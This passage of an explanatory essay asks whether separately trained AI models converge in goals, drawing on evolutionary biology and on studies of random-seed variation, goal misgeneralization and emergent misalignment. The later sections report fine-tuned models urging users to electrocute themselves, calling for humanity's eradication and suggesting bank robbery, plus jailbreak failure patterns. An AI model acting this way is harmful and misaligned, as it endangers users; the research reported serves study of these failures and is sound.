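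In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Daniel Grimmer regards training a language model as development within a lifetime, even though it uses an evolutionary quantity of data. He imagines a line of speakers stretching back 100,000 years. At 20,000 words a day, they would have heard about 730 billion words. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and developers now often use trillions. Weights also contain skills that no genome does, such as the ability to reply in French to the first message a model receives.

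**The training recipe as a genome.** In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes prefers to compare the training code to the genome. In his example of an agent that plays Pac-Man, training corresponds to a person's lifetime of learning, the trained agent to an adult, and the engineers to evolution. He points out that people have always designed learning algorithms themselves, and have used them to find things too complicated to design by hand, such as programs that recognize trucks in photographs.

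On this view each trained model is an individual. Its training recipe corresponds to the genome, except for the data, which correspond to the environment. Two runs of one recipe are like identical twins, usually with the same upbringing because they train on the same data, so they should agree more than human twins do. Models from different developers have different recipes, and no shared gene pool keeps their designs compatible. They should agree only as far as their recipes and data overlap, or as far as different recipes lead to the same result.

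**The reward model as reward circuitry.** A reward model is a network that scores another model's answers during training, usually after learning from human judgments. It resembles the inherited circuitry that makes sugar rewarding. If the analogy holds, models trained with the same reward model should share the errors it rewards, even if their architectures differ. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that developers can change what they reward, whereas people can't change what their brains find rewarding. A shared error from this source should therefore be easier to remove than the human sweet tooth. Babies also have reward circuitry from the start, but developers usually introduce a reward model only after a language model has learned from a vast amount of text, so the reward model can't be the cause of tendencies the language model already had.

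| What corresponds to the human case | Separate runs of one recipe | Models from different developers | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as genome | Could differ like separate species | Could differ even more | Clones with nearly identical drives |
| Training recipe as genome | Like identical twins with the same upbringing | Alike where their recipes and data overlap | One individual running many times |
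| Reward model as reward circuitry | Share the errors that the reward model rewards | Share errors if their reward models have the same faults | Share the same learned response to reward |

The training recipe is a better match for the genome than the weights are when we compare separately trained models, because each starts with random weights and has to learn almost everything, as a newborn does. If we compare copies of one model, the weights are the better match, because copies inherit them unchanged and differ only in what happens afterward. The reward model is one part of the recipe and is most useful for tracing a particular error to its cause.

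### When selection is equivalent to gradient descent

A mathematical result might seem to favor treating the weights as a genome. Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, proved that a simple form of mutation and selection takes steps that on average follow the gradient, as the steps of gradient descent do. His main proof makes six assumptions:

- every genome has a fixed fitness score;
- the genome is a list of a fixed number of continuously adjustable values;
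- mutations are equally likely in every direction;
- mutations are extremely small;
- one parent has two offspring, and one of these becomes the next parent;
- individuals never mix their genes.

The single-weight network described earlier shows why this works. With a weight of 1, its error has a slope of −16, and a step of gradient descent raises the weight by 0.8. Suppose instead that the network has two offspring, an exact copy and a mutant whose weight is higher or lower by 0.01, with equal chances. Suppose also that the mutant replaces the copy 58 percent of the time if its weight is higher, which reduces the error, and 42 percent of the time if its weight is lower. The average change in the weight is

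½ × 0.58 × 0.01 − ½ × 0.42 × 0.01 = 0.0008

If the slope were twice as steep, the advantage of a good mutation would double, and so would the average change. Selection therefore moves the weight in the same direction as gradient descent and in proportion to the slope, but its average step in this example is a thousand times smaller. Single steps are also much noisier in large networks. With 405 billion weights, only about 1/640,000 of the length of a typical random mutation lies along the gradient.

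*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for mutations of a network's weights. When the mutations are very small, the process is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise, which averages out over many runs. In simulations of shallow and deep networks, the correspondence also appeared with larger mutations.

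Biologists have long used related equations. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, cites one by Russell Lande from the 1970s:

change in average trait = genetic variance × slope of log average fitness

If the genetic variance in a plant's height is 4 square centimeters, and the log of average fitness rises by 0.01 for each extra centimeter, the average height will rise by 0.04 centimeters per generation. Grimmer also derives several standard training methods by adding a suitable kind of random drift to a model of asexual evolution.

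The equations apply to whatever varies and gets copied, so they don't determine which mapping is right. Whitelam and colleagues treat the weights that perform the task as the genome and apply mutation and selection to them directly. In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning*, Grimmer applies a similar equation but treats a network's starting weights and learning rule as the genome, and each network then learns during its own lifetime. In his model, every failure in childhood carries a risk of death, so selection favors networks that learn quickly. Which mapping fits a real system depends on what that system inherits and what it learns afterward.

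The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist also doubts that the equivalence means much. In Sourbut's model, the size of a step depends on the slope in a way that ordinary gradient descent does not require, and the noise has a different distribution. Sourbut replies that many practical training methods change the step size too, and that he never showed the noise was the same.

Nostalgebraist's other objection matters more for whether goals converge. A population of networks with even slightly different weights would soon split into many branches that evolve separately. Sourbut's main model avoids this by keeping only one parent at a time. He also sketches a version with a larger population, but assumes that genes eventually mix throughout it, which prevents new species from forming. Real evolution has produced millions of species, and biologists can compare those that faced similar problems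 separately.

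## Separate evolutionary lineages

If a separately trained model corresponds to a species rather than to a person, the uniformity within the human species is weak evidence of how alike models will be. Better evidence comes from lineages that evolved independently. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews this evidence, starting from a thought experiment by the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the tape of life to an early point and letting it run again. Gould doubted that anything like humans would evolve a second time, because he thought evolution was contingent, meaning that its outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone differently.

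### Kindness as an accident of history

Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, that a second run of evolution from around the jellyfish level would almost certainly produce values different from human ones.

In their account of empathy, early humans had to predict who was a friend and who might betray them. Each person's brain was much like the brains it had to predict, so evolution could reuse it as a model of them. But imagining someone else's pain also makes us feel a little of it, which is why people wince when they see a rock land on someone's toe. Friendship, romantic love and family love then merged into general goodwill, because they evolved before humans could reason explicitly about whom it was useful to help.

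A different order of events might have produced different values. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. These aliens might favor a relative who shares 50 percent of their genes over one who shares 12.5 percent, and cooperate with everyone else only by explicit agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about beings unlike themselves.

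The cub-killing lions mentioned earlier are a real example, since they too live in groups and care for their young. Killing other lions' cubs lets them have more of their own. Many other mammals, including some primates, do the same.

Yudkowsky and Soares present the story about empathy as a guess. Nobody can rerun evolution from a jellyfish to test it, but biologists can rerun evolution on a much smaller scale.

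### Twelve flasks of bacteria

*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) notes that biologists had often debated the role of history in evolution but rarely tested it. Richard Lenski began such a test in 1988 by founding twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain. The populations were genetically identical, except for a harmless marker in half of them.

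*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes the experiment's routine. Each day, researchers move 1 percent of each population into a flask of fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply 100-fold by the next day, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples that they can later revive. The bacteria reproduce by cloning and never move between populations, so the populations can diverge only through mutation, chance and selection. The experiment had reached 82,000 generations by November 2025, according to *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (Mauger, 2025).

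The twelve populations have changed in broadly the same direction. All of them grow faster and have larger cells than the ancestor, and they easily outcompete it in the flasks. *Dynamics of adaptation and diversification* (Lenski and Travisano, 1994) reports that fitness and cell size changed rapidly for about 2,000 generations and then much more slowly. At least three genes have mutated in all twelve populations, although the exact mutations usually differ.

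One population also evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen is present, which the other eleven have not. *E. coli* normally can't do this because it can't bring citrate into the cell. The liquid contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose, because citrate helps the bacteria absorb iron. Some bacteria in the population evolved the ability after about 31,000 generations. Their descendants improved on it, and shortly after generation 33,000 the population grew several-fold.

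### Replaying the citrate population

This result has two possible explanations. The change might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time. Or it might have depended on earlier mutations that this population happened to have. Blount and his colleagues tested the two explanations by restarting evolution from frozen samples taken at different points in the population's history. If only a single rare mutation mattered, early and late samples should be equally likely to evolve the ability.

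Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. If the ancestor's mutation rate had been 3.6 in 10 trillion, 8.4 trillion cells would have produced about three citrate users on average, and the chance of finding none would have been only about 5 percent, so the true rate is probably lower.

Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, report that replays from 270 individual bacteria produced 17 new citrate users. These came from 13 of the 270, all from generation 20,000 or later. The team also sequenced 29 genomes and worked out three stages:

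1. **Preparation.** Earlier mutations made the ability easier to evolve. At least two seem to have mattered. In the branch that had produced the original citrate users, 8 of 37 tested bacteria evolved the ability again, compared with 4 of 152 in two other branches.
2. **First appearance.** *E. coli* has a gene for a citrate transporter, but the gene is normally silent when oxygen is present. A stretch of DNA was duplicated, which put a copy of the gene next to a switch that is active in oxygen.
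3. **Improvement.** The first version barely worked. Bacteria that the researchers engineered to have it took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate, although each flask lasts only a day. Extra copies of the new arrangement later made growth on citrate much faster.

The value of the ability also changed over time. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) found that it would have helped the ancestor slightly, then became harmful as the bacteria adapted to glucose, and became slightly helpful again after further mutations, as Blount and colleagues recount in their 2018 review. So even a very useful trait can depend on events that selection for that trait did not cause.

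### What recurs and what varies

Another experiment separated the effects of adaptation, history and chance. After the twelve populations had spent 2,000 generations on glucose, researchers took one bacterium from each and founded three new populations from it. They grew all 36 on a different sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations. Changes common to all 36 show the effect of adaptation. Differences between the twelve ancestries show the effect of history, and differences between populations with the same ancestor show the effect of chance. The three effects resemble *b*, *d* and *r* in the sum of arrows used earlier.

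The populations varied greatly in fitness when first exposed to maltose, but their fitness later became much more similar. Travisano (1993) calculated that adaptation mattered almost five times as much as ancestry for their final fitness, and ancestry three times as much as chance. However, in *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution*, Travisano, Mongold and colleagues (1995) found that cell size, which is only weakly connected with fitness, depended more on ancestry.

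The original twelve populations show a similar contrast:

| Trait | Role in the glucose flasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Growth on glucose | Selection tests it every day | Improved in all twelve, to similar levels |
| Growth on maltose and lactose | None, because neither sugar is present | About 100 times as much variation between populations as for growth on glucose, after 2,000 generations |
| Growth on ribose, another sugar | None | All twelve lost the ability |
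| Growth on citrate | Very useful, but hard to evolve | One of twelve gained the ability |

Traits under direct selection tend to recur across populations, while the means of achieving them and their side effects depend more on each population's history. The loss of the ability to grow on ribose is an exception. All twelve populations lost this ability, which they never needed in the flasks, because a mobile piece of DNA caused similar deletions in each of them. Populations that start from the same ancestor can therefore develop the same side effects.

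As in the main pattern, the two runs of the toy network with two inputs agreed on what training rewarded and disagreed elsewhere. The ribose case suggests that models with common origins might sometimes agree even in conditions training never covered.

### Convergence in nature

Separate lineages also evolve similar traits outside the laboratory. Biologists call this convergence. Saber teeth, for example, evolved at least five times among meat-eating mammals. The paleontologist Simon Conway Morris concludes that evolution can take many routes but reaches a limited number of outcomes.

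Biologists can't tell from lists of examples how often convergence happens, because they rarely know how many lineages faced the same problem and solved it differently. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and long tongues, while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, thin finger. Other designs have appeared only once, including those of elephants, octopuses and the group that contains humans and their extinct relatives.

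The biologist Geerat Vermeij examined 78 major innovations and found that 55 had evolved more than once and 23 apparently only once. Those 23 were older on average, so some may also have evolved more than once, with the fossil evidence since lost. But Blount objects that Vermeij used a loose standard of independence, since distant relatives can inherit the same underlying genes. In a review, Blount and colleagues find that close relatives converge more often than distant ones, partly because they share more of the genes and patterns of growth that later evolution can modify.

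Distantly related animals share some basic drives. Octopuses and mammals both look for food when they are short of energy and learn to avoid things that hurt them. Any animal that moves around has to eat and avoid injury. But these similarities may not be entirely due to convergent evolution, because their common ancestor probably already had simple versions of both drives.

Parental care is a clearer case. Octopuses, earwigs, some fish and nearly all birds guard their eggs or young, although many of their relatives abandon theirs, so care must have evolved many times. It tends to appear where guarding a few young works better than producing many and leaving them, but it takes very different forms. Burying beetles feed their larvae on a carcass but kill some if there are too many for the food, so the drive to raise offspring can recur in another lineage without anything like a human parent's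 love for each child.

### Whether social drives recur too

In a December 2025 talk (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*), AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes the idea that human values are arbitrary. He argues that many animals have versions of the main human social drives because those drives are useful. Affection helps animals form alliances, play and curiosity help them explore, and anger leads them to punish those who exploit others. Cooperation has evolved independently many times, so he thinks a society of AI systems might arrive at similar values.

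Millidge says this requires agents with roughly equal power, something to gain from working together, and repeated dealings in which they remember who cheated. The agents must also have limited computing power, because one that could calculate exactly when cheating would benefit it would not need a general rule against stealing. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise trace human kindness to limited reasoning. They disagree with Millidge about how many other lineages would settle on the same shortcuts.

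Millidge's example of pets is weak evidence on that point. Dogs and humans both descend from early mammals that nursed their young, so a dog's affection may have the same origin as ours. If a run of evolution is counted from jellyfish-level animals onward, all mammals belong to the same run. Ants evolved more independently of us and cooperate on a huge scale, but close kinship within the colony may explain their cooperation without any general goodwill.

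The answer also depends on how precisely we describe a drive. One commenter on Millidge's talk suggests that evolution could have produced tool-using social animals whose instincts differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Another points out that "affection" can mean only linking certain companions with food, or it can include enjoying their company, grooming them and helping them get what they want. Affection in the first, looser sense is much more likely to recur, just as the bacteria often changed the same genes through different mutations.

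A useful drive may also extend to only some individuals. Lions' care for their own cubs does not protect other lions' cubs. AI systems could likewise develop something like affection for one another but not for humans. Millidge's argument is therefore a better reason to expect shared forms of cooperation than shared kindness.

### How far the comparison reaches

Lenski's experiment shows how repeatable selection is when the starting point and surroundings are the same. It can't show whether kindness would evolve again, because bacteria have no brains or values. Even its evidence on repeatability comes from unusually simple flasks with one main source of food, and Blount and colleagues note in their review that more complex environments often give populations more ways to diverge. Twelve populations are also too few to measure how likely a rare outcome is. One success in twelve is compatible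 with an underlying chance of anywhere from about 0.2 to 38 percent.

Natural lineages faced different environments, which makes it hard to tell why they diverged. Killing another male's cubs helps a male lion reproduce, partly because he controls a group of females for only a few years and they can conceive sooner once they stop nursing. Early humans lived differently, so the contrast between the two species may come more from different selection pressures than from accidents of history. Caribbean anoles evolved much the same set of body types on four islands, but day geckos on islands in the Indian Ocean evolved a different set. Either the islands or the lizards' earlier histories could explain the difference.

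N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by growing fission yeast in the conditions of an earlier experiment on budding yeast (*Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*). The two species are only distantly related but share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes. Ten of the 15 fission yeast populations survived for 10,000 generations, and all ten became fitter. Populations of the same species often adapted in similar ways, but the genes that changed repeatedly in fission yeast were different from those in budding yeast.

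The two species faced different problems in the same environment. The covered, unshaken containers held little oxygen, which was harder on fission yeast because it copes less well without it. Similarly, two AI models with different architectures could have difficulty with different parts of the same training data, and so learn different habits from it. But the models would still have much more in common than lions and humans did, so comparing them to lions and humans probably exaggerates how far their goals would diverge.

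## Identical training with different random seeds

Biologists can seldom find lineages that differ in only one respect. AI researchers can train the same network on the same data many times and change only the random seed, which usually sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Any difference between the goals these runs learn therefore comes from the seed. If the runs share a wrong goal, the cause lies in the training recipe, but researchers can't tell from this experiment whether other recipes would produce the same goal.

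### Maze agents and a yellow line

Di Langosco and colleagues, who ran the original CoinRun experiment, also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. Only the line earned reward, and it was always yellow, so "go to the yellow object" and "go to the line" earned the same reward. The researchers then tested the agents in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agents reliably went to the gem, which suggested that they had learned to seek a color rather than a shape.

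Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), training more than 1,000 agents and testing them on more than 10 million maze attempts. They found that the original test was flawed because the software shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20 percent of the time. They built a simpler maze with pure colors and objects that stayed visible, which also cut the computing time for one training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes.

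The researchers first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. Each agent had its own seed, which set its starting weights and training mazes, and all were tested on the same 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, while random movement took 96, so the researchers could tell a competent agent with an unexpected goal from one that was moving at random.

Most of the agents were competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents went to the line, while others still went to the gem. Their training differed only in the random seed, so the seed determined which object each agent pursued.

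### One color channel

The explanation lies in how a computer stores images. An agent receives three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
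|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Bright line | Bright line |
| Yellow gem | Bright gem | Bright gem |
| Red line | Bright line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Bright line |

An agent that relies on the red channel can't detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green channel detects both objects, but the green line looks exactly like the line from training. Nothing in the task favors one channel over the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and made them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, though many had no strong preference, probably because they had learned to use both channels. Agents' choices in this test accounted for 56 percent of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line.

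Much of the apparent preference for color over shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice of channel. The researchers suspect that nearly all of the first 100 agents agreed about the red line because of the textured backgrounds in those mazes. The colors of those backgrounds were not spread evenly over the three channels, and without the textures, the tests with red and green lines gave much more similar results. If the researchers are right, the agents shared a tendency because they all saw the same background pictures, and a developer who used other backgrounds could have produced agents with a different shared tendency.

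Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel carries any information. They expected no misgeneralization, but the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Rare exceptions

The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels, and gave each agent 11 tests with different pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were a single primary color. With this many tests, some odd results will occur by chance, but a strong preference across 1,000 mazes is unlikely to be a measurement error.

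If one run in 512 has a particular quirk, a researcher who trains ten agents has only about a 2 percent chance of seeing it. A 95 percent chance would take about 1,500 runs. Nobody can afford to train a leading model that many times, and a few runs that agree cannot rule out a rare exception.

### A hundred fine-tunes of BERT

Language researchers had found similar variation earlier. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained each copy further on a smaller dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 started with the same BERT weights and used the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small added part that gave the final answer.

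The fine-tuned models scored almost the same on new examples of the training task. But a model can do well on that task by using a shortcut and assuming that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the second sentence's words. McCoy and colleagues also tested the models on sentence pairs where this shortcut fails. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

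| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the training task | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% |
| Misleading phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 76% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 4% |

The last row shows that nearly every fine-tune wrongly judged that "the senators were helped by the managers" implies "the senators helped the managers". On the training task, all 100 fine-tunes also mislabeled the same 526 of 9,815 examples. Some of the dataset's own labels for these examples were arguably wrong, but independent errors would almost never coincide in all 100 models. Outside the training conditions, the fine-tunes made the same errors on some types of sentence and different errors on others.

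McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of the weights fit the training examples equally well, so small chance events decide which settings a run ends up with. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) supports this, reporting that the fine-tunes that used the shortcut and those that generalized better lie in separate basins, which are regions of low error with higher error between them.

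The researchers contrast their models with children, who learn similar grammar even though each hears different sentences. They suggest that stronger inductive biases or more varied training examples could make models agree. They also guess that models would vary even more if someone repeated BERT's original training as well as the fine-tuning.

### Four phases of training

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how runs with different seeds become more or less alike during pretraining. They used Pythia, a family of open models that includes several pretraining runs for each model size.

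A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The researchers compared two models, *p* and *q*, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(*p*, *q*) = sum over tokens of *p*(token) × log [*p*(token) / *q*(token)]

It is zero when the models give identical probabilities and grows as they disagree. Suppose that after "the sky is", one model gives "blue" a probability of 0.8 and "clear" 0.2, while another gives each 0.5. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.28 bits. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this quantity over pairs of seeds and thousands of positions in ordinary text. They found four phases:

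| Phase | Training steps | What happens | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Models give all tokens similar probabilities | Steady |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Models learn how common each token is | Falls quickly |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Models begin to use the context | Rises quickly |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onward | Predictions settle | Falls slowly in larger models |

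The models' prediction error fell throughout, so in the third phase every run was getting better at predicting the text while the runs were becoming less similar to one another.

In the last phase, runs of larger models reconverged faster. Runs of the smallest models barely reconverged, and ended training about as far apart as they had started. Runs came to agree on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but on rare words they ended up further apart than before training. The training text contains few examples of each rare word, so it does less to make the runs agree.

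Models' internal structure can converge across seeds, as well as their outputs. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) mapped how the parts of a language model respond to different kinds of token. The model had only 3 million weights, fewer than any that Fehlauer and colleagues studied, but the maps still looked remarkably similar across four seeds.

### Whether larger models are more alike

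These results support a broader argument that separate runs will become more alike as models grow. If two models predicted text perfectly, they would give the same probabilities, and larger models come closer to perfect prediction. In many experiments with other kinds of network, the variance between runs also rises with size at first and then falls. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, which may lead different runs to the same one.

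If the argument is right, *R* shrinks as models grow. With the earlier values of *B* = 4 and *D* = 3, reducing *R* from 1 to 0.1 would raise the expected similarity between runs of the same recipe from 0.875 to about 0.99. For models from different developers, it would rise only from 0.5 to 0.56, because *D* would still separate them.

The evidence on size is mixed, however. The largest models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied had 410 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a case in which the larger model varied more between runs. Over 1,000 runs fine-tuning each of two sizes of BERT on one language task, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 points for the larger one.

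A deeper problem is that models that agree on text like the training data can still disagree where training leaves behavior open. The two runs of the two-input toy network agreed perfectly in training but gave different answers elsewhere. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found the same pattern in small language models. They pretrained 278 models, identical except for their seeds, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as how far apart two of them are. The models never received the cities' coordinates, so they had to work out the geography from these statements.

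The researchers then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines that connect cities. In each fine-tuning example, all four cities came from the Americas or all four came from the rest of the world. The test mixed the two groups. The models' pretraining errors were within 5 percent of one another, and half of them scored at least 89 percent on new examples like those in fine-tuning. On the mixed test, their best scores ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Low pretraining error poorly predicted success on the mixed test, where only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest error were among the 15 best.

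The pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal activations. Training two poor models to match a good model's activations raised their scores on the mixed test to about 28 percent, but training a poor model to match the good model's outputs did not help. Two models can therefore behave almost identically and still respond differently to the same later training.

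Yang and Park also fine-tuned ten pretraining runs of each of two Pythia models on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Scores ranged from 21 to 32 percent for the model with 160 million weights and from 30 to 54 percent for the model with 410 million. The larger model did better, but its scores varied more between runs. On ordinary text, however, Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs of larger Pythia models agree more.

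### Repeating post-training

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant by teaching it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Several teams have repeated this stage with different seeds. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared the patterns of prompts on which different models' safety training failed. The correlation was 0.98 between models that shared a pretraining run, 0.81 between models with different pretraining seeds, and 0.78 when the pretraining data differed too.

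Other habits also seem to depend mostly on pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90 percent survival" to one with "10 percent mortality". They finetuned two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets, using three seeds for each combination. The strength of a bias varied moderately with the seed, but models with the same pretraining had more similar overall patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. The two pretrained models differed in both design and data, so this experiment can't show how much changing only the pretraining seed would affect the biases.

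Seeds can also change the size of a harmful effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned each of 12 open models twice, with different seeds, to write insecure code. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Two models became clearly misaligned both times, and three did so only once. But in those three, the average score moved in the harmful direction with both seeds, and only the larger shift was statistically significant. The seed may therefore have affected the size of the shift in these models more than its direction.

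*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a similar spread among five fine-tunes of each model it tested. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Part of that spread may come from randomness in the answers, since a model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question differently each time.

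### Variation between one model's answers

Researchers have to separate variation among a single model's answers from differences between models. Suppose each model's answers have a variance of 4, and the averages of separately trained models have a variance of 1. A researcher who takes one answer from each model will measure a total variance of 5, most of which comes from variation within each model. Averaging 20 answers from each model reduces the total to 1 + 4/20 = 1.2, which is much closer to the true variance between models.

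Statisticians usually measure variance by retraining a model, but for *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Their main result is that errors become less consistent as models reason or act for longer. Even among a model's answers to the same question, the longer half was much less consistent than the shorter half, although about equally accurate.

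In one family of models, larger versions made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were no more consistent and sometimes less. This does not contradict the argument that larger models are more alike across seeds, because two models could each repeat its own wrong answer every time but disagree with each other, or both could vary between the same two answers in the same proportions.

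Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on long tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If most failures are like this, shared wrong goals are a smaller part of the danger.

The result is limited because the researchers could measure consistent error only on tasks with a clear correct answer, and they believe the training objectives for those tasks were sound. They warn that as models become more capable and other errors shrink, a badly chosen objective could become the main source of error. Every run trained on that objective would tend to make the same mistake, so runs with different seeds would agree closely and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

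## Different harmful fine-tunes of one base model

The random-seed experiments repeated the same training and varied the seed. Researchers can also take copies of one base model, the trained checkpoint from which later versions are fine-tuned, and train each copy on a different set of harmful examples. If the copies become misaligned in the same way, the similarity must come from something other than the subject of the examples.

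### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that had security flaws. Afterward the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this spread of harmful behavior beyond the narrow training task emergent misalignment.

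Another language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which keeps nonsense out of the count. The measured rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model seems to have responded to what the code implied about its writer, as well as to the code itself.

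Other bad data has a similar effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious character because that character would be likely to give them, and its other habits become stronger too. If this is right, many different kinds of bad answers could strengthen the same character.

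### Nearly the same direction

Researchers have tested this idea by comparing activations in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. At each layer, the activations for each token form a list of 5,120 numbers. Researchers average these lists over a fine-tune's misaligned answers, then subtract the average over its aligned answers. The difference, called a misalignment direction, points from the average aligned activations to the average misaligned ones.

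Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows *u* and *v* agree in direction, whatever their lengths:

cosine similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (length of *u* × length of *v*)

Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Two random arrows with 5,120 numbers each are almost always close to perpendicular, with a similarity typically within about 0.014 of zero.

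Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared models fine-tuned from one Qwen2.5 checkpoint on different harmful datasets. Nadaf reports that the cosine similarities between the models' misalignment directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. The team also subtracted the part of one model's activations that lay along its misalignment direction, which cut its misalignment from 17 percent to 0.25 percent. Removing the same direction from two models fine-tuned on other data reduced their misalignment by 90 and 78 percent.

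### A persona that existed before the fine-tuning

Soligo and colleagues found their directions in models that were already misaligned. Nadaf looked for the source of such directions in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker.

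Nadaf did this for code, medicine, finance and sports, and for each subject kept the four directions that captured most of the difference, which together define a subspace. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. The model therefore represented a reckless speaker in much the same way in all four subjects.

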